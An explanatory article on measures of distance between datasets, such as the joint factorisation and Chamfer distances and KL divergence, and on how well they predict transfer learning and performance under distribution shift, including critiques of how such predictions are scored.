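# Distances between datasets, and how well they predict transfer and performance under distribution shift

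## What a distance between datasets is, and what it is asked to predict

A dataset distance is a number that measures how much two collections of data differ. Statisticians use such numbers to judge whether two samples came from the same population. In machine learning, developers mainly use them to predict how well a model trained on one collection will perform on another, before they pay to train the model or label the second collection.

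A team might need to forecast where cars and cyclists will be in three seconds at a particular city junction. It has a few hundred recordings from the junction, too few to train a good model from scratch. It could also train on one of three large public collections: drone footage of motorways, recordings from sensor-equipped cars in big cities, or drone footage of roundabouts. The team can afford only one training run, so it cannot train a model on each collection and keep the best. Computing the distance from each collection to the junction recordings costs very little by comparison. If the distance predicts transfer well, the nearest collection is the one to train on.

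That "if" covers both whether a measure detects a difference between datasets and whether the difference affects a model's performance. With enough data, a statistical test will detect almost any difference, including a one per cent change in the brightness of every image, but a model may perform just as well after the change. A difference can also ruin a model's performance while the distance remains zero, as a later example shows.

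### Points or samples

A dataset can be viewed both as a set of points in space and as a sample from a distribution, the underlying process that makes some data points likely and others rare. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) opens its review of 118 methods with these two views.

A distance can compare datasets as sets of points or as samples from distributions, and the two approaches can give different answers. Suppose someone randomly splits 10,000 photographs from one camera into two groups. No photograph is in both groups, but both are samples from the same distribution, which depends on the camera and its surroundings. A measure built on points, such as how far each photograph lies from its nearest counterpart in the other group, will be above zero. A measure built on distributions estimates how far apart the underlying distributions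 are, so here it should be zero, up to sampling error.

The two views also differ when examples are repeated. If someone copies every dog photograph in the left pile ten times, the distance from each photograph in the right pile to its nearest neighbour on the left does not change. But dogs now make up a larger share of the left pile, and a comparison of distributions will reflect that.

Writing two datasets as tables, with one row per data point, and subtracting one from the other is a poor way to measure the distance between them. Morais, Alikhani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wireless Dataset Similarity* that the tables need the same number of rows, and that shuffling the rows can change the answer. The order of rows in a dataset usually means nothing, so it shouldn't affect the distance.

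### Features

Both views need each data point to have a position, and raw values make poor positions. Two photographs of the same dog, one shifted by ten pixels, may differ at nearly every pixel. Raw data can also have too many dimensions. Each data point in the radio data that Morais and colleagues study is a 32-by-32 grid, or 1,024 numbers, and estimating a distribution over that many dimensions takes a very large dataset.

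Researchers therefore usually compute distances on features, also called an embedding. This is a shorter vector of numbers that represents a data point, often taken from inside a trained neural network. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 datasets of moving road users, the kind the team at the junction has to choose among. They trained one network on all 24 to reconstruct the motion it received and predict the motion that followed. The network turns each traffic scene into a vector of 32 numbers, and the mean and spread of a dataset's vectors represent the whole dataset.

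A distance computed on features depends on the network that produces them, so a different network gives different distances and may change which dataset is nearest. Both datasets also have to be encoded in the same way. Morais and colleagues warn that embeddings fitted separately may not be consistent with each other, in which case the distances between them are likely to be wrong.

### Source, target and transfer

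The source is the dataset a model is trained on, and the target is the dataset it is then used on or adapted to. Transfer performance is how well the source-trained model does on the target, either with no further training (zero-shot transfer) or after further training on target data (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning can update the whole network or only its last layers.

Zero-shot transfer and fine-tuning benefit from different sources. A model that receives no target data can use only what it learned from the source, so a source close to the target is a reasonable choice. A fine-tuned model also learns from target data, so the source is useful for what the target data lacks. *Cats, not CAT scans* (2021), a study of pre-training for medical images, points out that the dataset most similar to the target is the target itself, which adds nothing. In that study, expert judgements of similarity correlated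 with the benefit of pre-training at 0.24 and a computed distance at −0.11, neither of them statistically significant. ImageNet, a huge collection of everyday photographs, was far from most of the medical datasets, but pre-training on it helped with most of them. Pre-training on a chest X-ray collection sometimes made the result worse (negative transfer), probably because the collection was too different from the other datasets.

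Studies also differ in what they count as transfer performance. Raw accuracy on the target mixes the effect of distance with the difficulty of the target, because a hard target yields low accuracy from every source. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, instead use the relative fall in error compared with training on the target alone. Morais and colleagues use the drop from a model's score on test data from its own source. Because the choice of measure can affect how well a distance appears to predict transfer, *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) reports both absolute and relative performance, for four sources and 12 targets. Most of the distances it tested predicted relative performance well, but the best predictor varied with the source.

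### Three ways for data to shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one it meets in use. Write *x* for an input and *y* for its label. The joint distribution of the two splits in either of two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y* | *x*) P(*x*) = P(*x* | *y*) P(*y*)

Shifts are usually named for which factor changes and which stays fixed, as in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025).

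In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes, but the relation of inputs to labels, P(*y* | *x*), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The night images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

In label shift, the label proportions, P(*y*), change, while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(*x* | *y*), stays the same. For example, a clinic sees many flu patients in January and few in July, but flu patients cough the same way in both months.

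In concept shift, P(*y* | *x*) changes while P(*x*) stays the same, so the same inputs come with different labels. For example, if a person from Bergen and a person from Seville each label the same list of temperatures "warm" or "cool", they will probably disagree about 20 degrees.

Covariate shift and label shift are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference subtle. Fewer people have flu in July than in January, so there are fewer flu-like coughs among the inputs, and P(*x*) changes along with P(*y*). The same cough is also weaker evidence of flu in July, so P(*y* | *x*) changes too. Real datasets tend to differ in several of these ways at once.

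Many distances cannot detect concept shift because they compare only inputs. Often the target has no labels, since avoiding the expense of labelling it was part of the reason for computing a distance. The Bergen list and the Seville list have identical inputs, so any distance based on inputs alone is zero, yet a model trained on the Bergen labels will still get many of the Seville labels wrong. A better formula cannot fix this, because the inputs do not contain the missing information. Theorists look for guarantees that the error on the target is at most the error on the source plus some measure of the shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) poses the problem in those terms and includes the labels in the comparison. It also allows one input to carry different labels at random, as happens when labels are noisy.

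### The metric axioms, and why useful measures break them

In mathematics, a metric is a distance that obeys four rules. It is never negative, it is zero exactly when the two things are the same, it is the same in both directions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. "Dataset distance" is a looser term, and many dataset distances break at least one of these rules.

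The "only then" in the second rule no longer holds when a measure compares summaries of the datasets. If the summary is the average feature vector, two datasets with the same average are at distance zero, however different their spread. Summarising is sometimes worthwhile despite this.

Researchers deliberately drop the symmetry requirement because transfer has a direction. Gao and Chaudhari (2020), in *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks*, measured how far a network's weights move during fine-tuning. The path from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had length 554.2, while the reverse path had length 20.6. A symmetric measure that they ran for comparison gave 0.149 both ways, since no symmetric measure can distinguish the two directions. They also found asymmetry within CIFAR-10, where moving from all ten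 classes to the six animal classes was easier than the reverse, as one would expect when the target is part of the source.

Westny and colleagues chose the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence with this in mind. It measures how badly one distribution approximates another, and it grows fastest where the target has points that the source hardly ever produces. A broad source can cover a narrow target, but not the reverse. The divergence was 358 with nuScenes, a driving dataset, as the target and the larger Waymo Open Motion Dataset as the source, and 36,602 with the roles swapped. Earlier studies had found that models trained on the Waymo data do notably better on nuScenes than models trained on nuScenes do on the Waymo data.

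The KL divergence also breaks the triangle inequality. Consider three normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at 0, 1 and 2. The divergence is 0.5 from the first to the second and 0.5 from the second to the third, but 2.0 from the first to the third, which is twice the sum of the two steps. This happens because the divergence here grows with the square of the gap between the centres. It doesn't affect the team at the junction, which can rank its three candidates with three direct comparisons. It would matter to someone who wanted to skip comparisons, for instance by ruling out a dataset because it is close to another that is already known to be far.

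### The families of measures

The joint factorisation distance describes both datasets with one shared set of non-negative parts and compares how much each dataset uses each part. The Chamfer distance averages the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other dataset, then adds the averages for the two directions. Divergences compare the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same points. The related proxy A-distance measures how well a classifier can tell which dataset a point came from. The Fréchet distance fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each dataset's features and compares the two fits. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average feature vectors in a space defined by a similarity function called the kernel. The optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD) is the smallest total distance needed to move one labelled dataset onto another. It compares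 labels by comparing the points that carry them.

### Scoring a distance as a predictor

Testing whether a distance predicts anything requires doing the training that the distance was meant to avoid. Morais and colleagues describe the usual procedure. Researchers train a model on each of several datasets, test every model on every dataset, and put the results in a grid. They fill a second grid with the distances between the datasets, then compute the correlation between corresponding cells of the two grids.

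Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are both common. Pearson's measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's first replaces each value with its rank, so any curve that always rises scores 1. A good distance correlates positively with error and negatively with accuracy. The formula that Morais and colleagues give includes pairs of each dataset with itself. The loss of performance for these pairs is zero by definition and the distance is usually small, so including them tends to raise the correlation even if the distance doesn't predict transfer between different datasets. Westny and colleagues leave them out. Over the 24 × 23 = 552 ordered pairs of different datasets in their study, the KL divergence has a Spearman correlation of 0.811 with zero-shot error.

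The other way to score a distance is to measure how closely it predicts accuracy. Researchers fit a line from distance to accuracy on some datasets, use the line to predict accuracy on others, and report the mean absolute error, which is the average gap in percentage points between predicted and actual accuracy. This error can be large even when distance and accuracy are highly correlated. In the following invented example, the line fitted to earlier datasets predicts an accuracy of 95 minus 50 times the distance for each of four new targets.

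| Target (invented) | Distance | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 90% | 71% | 19 |
| B | 0.2 | 85% | 62% | 23 |
| C | 0.3 | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| D | 0.4 | 75% | 41% | 34 |

The Spearman correlation between distance and accuracy is −1, so distance ranks the targets perfectly, and the Pearson correlation is −0.998. But the mean absolute error of the predicted accuracies is 26.5 points. Someone who used the model on target D expecting 75% accuracy would get a model that is wrong more often than right. Conversely, if four targets have actual accuracies of 80, 81, 82 and 83%, predicting 81.5% for all of them gives a mean absolute error of one point but does not rank them.

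The score therefore has to fit the decision. The team at the junction is choosing a source dataset, so it needs to know only how the candidates rank. Someone deciding whether a model already in use is still good enough for a new hospital or city needs an estimate of how well it will perform there.

Even for choosing a source, a correlation over all pairs can mislead, because the team has one target and the correlation mixes many. In another invented case, an easy target has three candidate sources at distances 1, 2 and 3, which give accuracies of 90, 91 and 92%. A hard target has three at distances 11, 12 and 13, which give 50, 51 and 52%. The Pearson correlation over the six pairs is −0.98, but it reflects the difference in difficulty between the targets, which doesn't help the team choose a source. For both targets, the nearest source gives the lowest accuracy.

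Westny and colleagues therefore also scored the choice of source. For each of the 24 targets, they took the nearest source by KL divergence and checked its actual performance. It was among the best three candidates for 83.3% of the targets, and its average rank was 3.00 out of 23. These figures are more useful than the 0.811, and more modest, since the typical pick was good but not the best.

A score should also be compared with a simple baseline. In the same study, the ratio of average speeds in the two datasets, which requires no neural network, reached a correlation of 0.624. The learned distance does better, but this simple ratio captured much of the signal. In the related field of choosing among pre-trained models, *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) found that simple rules that ignore the target dataset could outperform sophisticated measures on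 widely used benchmarks. In the same field, *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) cites a study by Agostinelli and colleagues, with 715,000 variations of the experiment, in which small changes to the source models, the target dataset or the evaluation measure led to different conclusions about which metric was best.

### Why pairs that share a dataset are not independent

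Grids like this produce many pairs from few datasets. *Have I Solved This Before?* (2026), a study of image segmentation, computes its correlations over 1,406 pairs and assesses them by p-value. A set of 38 datasets yields that many ordered pairs (38 × 37). Ordinary p-values are calculated as if the pairs were independent, but they aren't, because many share a dataset.

In the driving study, each dataset is in 46 of the 552 pairs, 23 times as source and 23 times as target. The Waymo dataset was an unusually hard target, on which only two sources did reasonably well. Whatever makes it hard, perhaps busy junctions or noisy tracking, raises the error in all 23 pairs where it is the target, so the difficulty of this one dataset enters the correlation 23 times.

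Social scientists have the same problem with data on pairs of countries, where anything peculiar about one country affects each of its trade flows or wars. *Dyadic Regression* (2019) states that ignoring this overlap typically makes standard errors too small and false positives too common. The driving study reports a correlation of 0.811 with a 95% interval from 0.782 to 0.840, about the width that 552 independent observations would give. With only 24 independent observations, the interval for the same correlation would run from roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The real uncertainty probably lies between the two.

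Different datasets can also be related. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) notes that the standard correction still understates uncertainty when pairs with no member in common depend on each other. Five of the 24 driving datasets are conventionally split subsets of two older pedestrian collections, so even 24 overstates the number of independent datasets.

One remedy is the Mantel test, which ecologists use to compare tables of distances between species. It shuffles the names of the datasets in one grid, moving each dataset's row and column together, and recomputes the correlation many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as strong as the original. Moving rows and columns together preserves the overlap between pairs, so an unusual dataset still affects only the pairs that include it. Gao and Chaudhari applied the test to five groups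 of classes from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Neither distances between the raw pixels (p = 0.22) nor distances between features (p = 0.40) were significantly correlated with the difficulty of fine-tuning.

With four datasets, the test has only 24 possible arrangements of the names, so if the original arrangement is counted, the p-value cannot fall below about 0.04, however good the distance is. In a comparison of four tasks, Gao and Chaudhari tested their table of fine-tuning distances against itself and got p = 0.09.

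## The joint factorisation distance

Friedman, Maina-Kilaas and colleagues (2022), in *An Interpretable Joint Nonnegative Matrix Factorization-Based Point Cloud Distance Measure*, proposed the joint factorisation distance to measure how far apart two datasets are and show which shared parts contribute differently to the two datasets.

Most of their experiments use Swimmer, a toy dataset that researchers often use to test such methods. It has 256 black-and-white images of 11 by 20 pixels, each showing a stick figure with a torso and four limbs. Each limb can take four positions, and the dataset contains every combination once. A person would divide the images into 17 parts, the torso and 16 limb positions, so it is easy to check whether an algorithm has found them.

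### Splitting data into parts

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) starts from a table X with one column per data point and no negative entries. For Swimmer, X has 220 rows, one per pixel, and 256 columns. The method looks for two smaller non-negative tables whose product is close to X:

X ≈ AS

Each column of A is a part, which for Swimmer is an image of 220 pixels. Each column of S lists how much of every part goes into one data point. The user chooses the number of parts, *k*, called the rank. The algorithm adjusts A and S to reduce the sum of the squared differences between X and AS.

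Since nothing can be negative, parts can't cancel each other out, so they tend to be ones that people recognise. Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, mention an early experiment that split photographs of faces into eyes, noses and lips.

The joint version places two datasets side by side and factorises them together:

[X₁ X₂] ≈ A[S₁ S₂]

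Both datasets now share the parts in A, and each has its own coefficients, S₁ or S₂. The datasets may contain different numbers of points, but every point needs the same number of entries. Photographs of different sizes need resizing first, and texts need a common vocabulary. The requirement that entries be non-negative is a bigger obstacle, because neural network features often have negative values.

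### From coefficients to a distance

The algorithm of Friedman and colleagues has six steps:

1. Scale every data point so that its entries average one. (Points that are almost entirely zero stay as they are.)
2. Factorise the two datasets jointly into *k* parts.
3. For each part, find the largest coefficient in either dataset and draw a random threshold between zero and that value.
4. Work out what share of each dataset's points have a coefficient below the threshold, and subtract the share for X₁ from the share for X₂.
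5. Repeat with many thresholds and average the results. This gives each part a score between −1 and 1, which is positive if X₁ uses the part more.
6. Add up the absolute values of the scores.

Suppose one part has coefficients 0, 2, 4 and 4 in the first dataset and 0, 0, 0 and 2 in the second. With a threshold of 1, a quarter of the first dataset and three quarters of the second fall below it, a gap of 0.5. With a threshold of 3, half of the first and all of the second do, so the gap is again 0.5. The part's score is 0.5.

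The paper illustrates the output with three parts that score [−0.500, 0.001, 0.998]. The distance is 0.500 + 0.001 + 0.998 = 1.499, out of a possible 3. Friedman and colleagues interpret the scores to mean that the first part appears in both datasets but more often in X₂, the second appears equally in both, and the third appears almost only in X₁.

A little arithmetic shows that the scores are more ambiguous than that. If a coefficient never exceeds some maximum, the share of points above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from zero to the maximum, equals the mean coefficient divided by the maximum. With enough thresholds, the score of a part is therefore

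(mean coefficient in X₁ − mean coefficient in X₂) / largest coefficient

In the example with four points each, this gives (2.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.5, as before. So only the means of the coefficients affect the result, even though the algorithm compares their whole distributions. If half the points in one dataset have a coefficient of 0 and half have 2, while every point in the other has 1, the part scores zero. This is because the method averages the gaps between the two distributions with their signs, so a gap in one direction cancels a gap in the other. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to which Friedman and colleagues liken their method, instead takes the largest gap, which is 0.5 in this example.

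Under this formula, a part can also get a low score even if only one dataset uses it. If a quarter of the points in X₁ use a part at full strength and no point in X₂ uses it, its score is 0.25. The −0.500 in the paper's illustration could come from a part that both datasets use, or from one that half the points in X₂ use at full strength and no point in X₁ uses. A score of 0.998 requires nearly every point in X₁ to use the part at close to full strength. Because the largest coefficient is in the denominator, a single extreme data point can shrink a part's score.

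### Six properties, tested on Swimmer

Friedman and colleagues list six properties that a distance should have, all of which the Chamfer distance, based on nearest neighbours, satisfies:

- Symmetry: swapping the datasets leaves the distance unchanged and flips the sign of every score.
- Self-similarity: a dataset is at distance zero from itself.
- Permutation invariance: reordering the points changes nothing.
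- Scaling invariance: multiplying all the data by one positive number changes nothing.
- Large subsets: a dataset is close to any large subset of itself, and closer the larger the subset.
- Additive noise: a little noise produces a small distance, which grows with the noise.

They then compared Swimmer with altered copies of itself, using ten parts and averaging over 50 trials. The noise is a random number between 0 and 1 for each pixel.

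| Swimmer compared with | Joint factorisation distance | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|
| itself | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| a reordered copy | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| a copy multiplied by 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| a copy with 10% of images removed | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| a copy with noise added | 1.509 | 0.741 |
| noise alone | 2.297 | 1.560 |

Both distances for the multiplied copy are zero because the first step of the algorithm rescales each image to have a mean of one. Friedman and colleagues applied this step before computing either distance, so the zeros are not evidence about the factorisation. Because the step rescales each image separately, it also erases differences in brightness between images, which some models depend on.

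The table has no row for symmetry. Swapping the datasets flips the signs if the algorithm finds the same factorisation both times, but it may find a different one, as discussed below.

Friedman and colleagues count it as an advantage that their measure distinguishes Swimmer from a copy with a tenth of its images missing. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether a dataset is treated as a fixed set of points or as a sample from a distribution. They removed the images at random, so the remaining ones are a fair sample of the original, and a measure that compares underlying distributions should give roughly zero. Chance alone would produce a value about as large as the one they found. If each part appears in a quarter of the images, randomly dropping 26 of the 256 images typically shifts a part's score by about 0.007, or 0.07 over ten parts.

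The Chamfer distance of 0.000 in the same row is harder to explain. *Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using Linear Optimization* (2013), which uses the same 11-by-20 version of Swimmer, describes the limbs as three pixels each and not overlapping. A removed image should therefore differ from its nearest neighbour among the rest at six pixels, because one limb is in a different position, and the distance should be above zero.

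The two columns have different units, so it is fairer to compare them after dividing each figure by the same measure's value for pure noise. Noisy swimmers are then 66% as far away as pure noise by joint factorisation and 48% by Chamfer. The raw figures, 1.509 and 0.741, don't show that the joint factorisation distance is twice as sensitive to noise.

The added noise is also heavy. A swimmer has 26 white pixels out of 220, an average brightness of about 0.12, while the noise averages 0.5. In one trial, a single nearly white part, used by the noisy images but hardly at all by the clean ones, contributed 0.901 to the total distance of 1.517. The other nine parts resembled pieces of swimmers and contributed between 0.058 and 0.079 each, with the clean images using them more. This is probably because scaling an image to an average brightness of one makes the swimmer fainter when noise supplies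 most of the brightness. At lower noise levels, both measures rose steadily with the noise.

### How far is far?

The largest possible distance equals the number of parts, which is ten in these experiments, but the distance for pure noise is only 2.297. Friedman and colleagues suggest using the noise value as a baseline for other distances.

The formula with the means shows why the upper limit is so hard to reach. A part scores 1 or −1 only if every point in one dataset uses it at full strength and no point in the other uses it at all. If every part did so, the points within each dataset would all be identical. In Swimmer, each limb position appears in only a quarter of the images. Even if the algorithm found all 16 positions exactly and the other dataset used none of them, they would contribute only 16 × 0.25 = 4 in total. Datasets with more internal variety tend to get lower scores for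 this reason alone, so comparing distances across different kinds of data is risky.

The most interesting result in the paper comes from inverting Swimmer, so that a black figure appears on a white background. The distance between the original and inverted images is 2.054, or 89% of the distance to pure noise. But the scores of the individual parts are quite different from those for noise. Two parts score −0.999 and 1.000, so each belongs to one dataset. The other eight score at most 0.017 in absolute value, so both datasets use them equally. These shared parts are white patches where limbs can be. In the original images a patch adds a limb to the torso, and in the inverted ones it fills a position where there is no limb. From the distance alone, the inverted images would seem nearly as different from the originals as noise is, but the scores show that the two datasets share most of their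 structure.

The paper's other dataset is 20 Newsgroups, about 20,000 messages from 20 online discussion groups. Friedman and colleagues represented each message by its word counts, giving less weight to words common throughout the dataset. They sampled 100 messages from each group and computed the distance between each pair of groups. They averaged these distances over 50 such samples, then sorted the groups into six clusters.

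Both distances produced sensible clusters, but neither reproduced the official division into six subjects. Both put hockey with baseball. The Chamfer distance correctly isolated the computing groups, and it put medicine with space but cryptography with atheism and politics. Joint factorisation put the for-sale group with the computing groups and split atheism and politics into two clusters, which also included medicine.

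Friedman and colleagues report that joint factorisation gave tighter clusters, meaning a lower ratio of within-cluster to between-cluster distances. This is weak evidence, because adding a constant to every distance changes the ratio without changing the clusters. For example, distances of 1 within clusters and 2 between them give a ratio of 0.5, but adding 10 to both raises it to 0.92. The Chamfer distance probably includes such a constant here, because even two messages on the same topic share few words, so the nearest neighbour is still far away. A test against the official subjects would be more informative, and neither measure is clearly better on that test.

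### One dataset, several factorisations

The distance depends on a factorisation that is not unique. Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, explain that the usual algorithms find only a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, with no guarantee that it is close to the best one. Different random starting points can lead to different solutions.

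Even an exact factorisation may not be unique. Every swimmer has a torso, so the factorisation can attach the torso to the parts for one limb or divide it among all four. Khalafyan and colleagues found that the division depended on the random starting point. This particular ambiguity does not affect the distance, because it changes what the parts look like but not how often they appear in each image.

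Other ambiguities change the distance completely. Pan and Doshi-Velez give an example with four data points that one can think of as stick figures with one arm, up or down, and one leg, in or out. Put two of the figures in one dataset (arm up with leg in, arm down with leg out) and the other two in a second dataset (arm down with leg in, arm up with leg out). Two factorisations with four parts fit these figures exactly:

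- If the parts are the four limb positions, each position appears in half of both datasets. Every score is zero, so the distance is 0.
- If the parts are the four whole figures, the datasets share no part. Each part appears in half of one dataset, so the scores are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the distance is 2.

The distance for the same data is 0 or 2, depending on which solution the algorithm reaches. It can be 0 even though the datasets have no figure in common, because the measure checks each part separately and cannot detect that the datasets combine the parts differently.

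The choice of rank matters as well. *Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using Linear Optimization* shows that an exact factorisation of Swimmer needs 16 parts, so the ten that Friedman and colleagues used cannot reproduce the images exactly. They don't say why they chose ten, and they give no rank for the newsgroups. Khalafyan and colleagues propose using the smallest number of parts for which every pixel of every image is relatively brighter in at least one part and relatively dimmer in another. This gives 14 for their version of Swimmer, and they found that parts were stable across starting points near the rank their rule picks. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) uses sensitivity to the starting point to guide the choice of rank. Neither method was available to Friedman and colleagues, but anyone using the distance now could at least run it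 from several starting points and report how much it varies.

The algorithm computes the distance from only the coefficients in S₁ and S₂ and ignores the remaining error between the data and the product of the tables, so the distance does not reveal a poor fit. It can therefore be small when two datasets differ mainly in details that the *k* parts cannot represent. It also ignores labels, so it cannot detect concept shift.

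### Does any of this predict transfer?

Friedman and colleagues name transfer learning as a possible application but do not test it, and no later study seems to have done so. There is a theoretical reason to doubt that the total distance would predict fine-tuning results. *Features are fate* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of transfer learning, that transfer can succeed between distributions that are arbitrarily far apart. If source and target depend on the same features and training on the source has produced those features, only the final weights need relearning. The inverted swimmers may be an example, since the distance is large but eight of the ten parts are shared. For fine-tuning, the number of shared parts might be a better predictor than the distance.

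Related measures compare subspaces, the main directions in which the data vary. These directions come from the singular value decomposition, which allows negative numbers, so they don't correspond to recognisable parts as NMF's do. Unlike NMF, though, the decomposition always finds the best fit. Vahidian, Morafah and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Distribution Similarity Identification in Clustered Federated Learning*, represented each dataset by its two main directions and measured the smallest angle between the planes they span. They used such angles to decide which owners of private data should train a model together. CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, was only 6.13 degrees from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. SVHN was 64.86 degrees from USPS, a set of handwritten digits, even though both show digits. The angle evidently reflects what the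 images look like more than what they depict, so it is a doubtful guide for choosing source datasets for a digit classifier.

Gu, Kamath and Wu (2023), in *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance*, used a model to compute the subspaces. They passed a batch of examples from each dataset through the same network and recorded the gradients, which show how to change the weights to reduce the error on each example. Their measure is the distance between the main directions of the two sets of gradients. They wanted to choose public data to support training on sensitive data, where privacy rules require adding noise that makes learning harder.

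In one test, a model trained first on a public dataset and then on HAM10000, a collection of skin images. Performance is measured by the area under the curve (AUC), where random guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%.

| Public dataset | Distance to HAM10000 | AUC after private training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 images from HAM10000 itself | 0.50 | 87.06% |
| another skin dataset | 0.68 | 85.53% |
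| none | – | 85.40% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 0.73 | 84.92% |
| chest X-rays | 0.73 | 84.88% |

Closer datasets helped more, and the same held with a different training method for all four private datasets tested. Each comparison had only three candidates, so a random ranking would be correct one time in six, but rarely for all four datasets. Surprisingly, CIFAR-100 was closer to the private CIFAR-10 data than other CIFAR-10 images were, and it also led to higher accuracy.

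The distance was less useful for deciding whether to use public data at all. A developer could use it to pick the best candidate and still get worse results than with no public data. In the table, a dataset at a distance of 0.68 helped slightly. But with the other training method, CIFAR-100, at a distance of 0.55 from a chest X-ray collection, lowered the AUC from 64.90% without public data to 48.80%.

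The recent methods closest to joint factorisation use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents the internal activity of a larger model using a few features out of many thousands, most of which correspond to a recognisable concept. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare two text datasets by measuring how often each feature occurs in each dataset and taking the difference. This is much like comparing the mean use of shared parts, but the features are fixed in advance, so each pair of datasets doesn't need a new factorisation and the result doesn't depend on where a factorisation starts. They tested the method on known differences, such as film genres, and judged the top features to match them with an average score of 0.75 out of 1. *LatentDiff* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to compare large image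 collections. Both methods aim to describe differences between datasets rather than predict transfer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, tried to predict which subjects a language model would get better or worse at after fine-tuning on 817 mathematics problems. They put a few worked solutions in the model's prompt, identified the 100 features that changed most, and scored each subject by how strongly its material involved those features. In one model, 57 of the 100 features were also among the 100 that changed most in actual fine-tuning. For three models, the scores had a correlation above 0.7 with the size of the change in performance.

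The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because Zhang and colleagues computed it only on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes. Leaving out the middle usually raises a correlation, and a developer who hasn't yet fine-tuned the model can't make that selection. The score also predicts the size of a change but not its direction. In these experiments nearly every subject got worse, with engineering losing 9.8% and law 0.19% in one model, so a high score in effect predicted a large loss. When they trained a model by reinforcement learning instead, the correlation was low, mainly because the features that would change could no longer be predicted from the prompt.

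## The Chamfer distance

The joint factorisation distance depends on how well an algorithm fits a set of parts. The Chamfer distance needs no fitting, only the distance from each point in one dataset to its nearest neighbour in the other. For datasets X and Y, the average in one direction is

D(X → Y) = (1/|X|) Σ min ‖*x* − *y*‖²

Here |X| is the number of points in X, the sum runs over every *x* in X, and the minimum is over every *y* in Y. The Chamfer distance adds the two directions:

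d(X, Y) = D(X → Y) + D(Y → X)

Friedman and colleagues used this form, but other researchers sum the distances instead of averaging them, halve the total, or leave out the squares. Scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. Squaring gives outliers more weight. In a dataset of 100 points, one point that lies 10 units from its nearest neighbor in the other dataset adds 1 to the average with squaring and 0.1 without it.

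### From shapes to datasets

The Chamfer distance takes its name from chamfer matching, a technique for matching images. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) cites papers on the technique from 1977 and 1988. The distance later became standard for comparing 3D shapes made of points. *A Point Set Generation Network for 3D Object Reconstruction* (Fan, Su and Guibas, 2016) used it to train a network that turns one photograph into a cloud of 1,024 3D points. The task needed a measure that was quick to compute, changed smoothly as points moved, ignored the order of the points and tolerated a few stray points. A dataset in feature space is also a cloud of points, but usually in hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of three.

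The Chamfer distance is not a metric because, as Fan and colleagues note, it violates the triangle inequality. Suppose A = {0}, B = {0, 10} and C = {10}. The distance from A to B is 50, because A's only point is also in B, and B's two points are at squared distances of 0 and 100 from A, which average 50. The distance from B to C is also 50. But the distance from A to C is 100 + 100 = 200, twice the sum of the other two distances. The inequality also fails without squaring, when the distances are 5, 5 and 20. A mixed dataset can therefore be fairly close to two datasets that are far from each other, so two collections that are both close to ImageNet may have little in common.

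The distance can also be zero for datasets that differ only in how often they repeat a point, such as {0, 0, 0, 1} and {0, 1}.

### Removing points

The Chamfer distance between {0, 1, 2, 3} and {0, 1, 2} is 0.25. Three of the four points in the larger set have an exact match in the smaller set, and the fourth is at a squared distance of 1 from its nearest neighbour, so the average squared distance is 0.25. In the other direction, every point has an exact match, so the average is 0.

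The average from a subset to the full dataset is always zero. The average from the full dataset to the subset is zero only if every removed point leaves an exact copy behind. Friedman and colleagues report a score of 0.000 for the reduced Swimmer dataset, which repeated images don't obviously explain because the standard version has none. By a rough calculation, the score should have been about 0.02. Their copy of the dataset may contain repeated images, or their program may have computed only the direction from the subset to the full set, but the paper doesn't settle the question.

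### One direction at a time

Vashist and colleagues measure the two directions separately to judge image generators. Their Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one, so a high value means the generated images are unlike real ones. Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one, and a high value means the generator misses some kinds of real image. A generator that makes flawless pictures of a single dog breed does well on fidelity but badly on coverage. Vashist and colleagues don't square the distances, and they sometimes average over the *K* nearest neighbours instead of using only the nearest.

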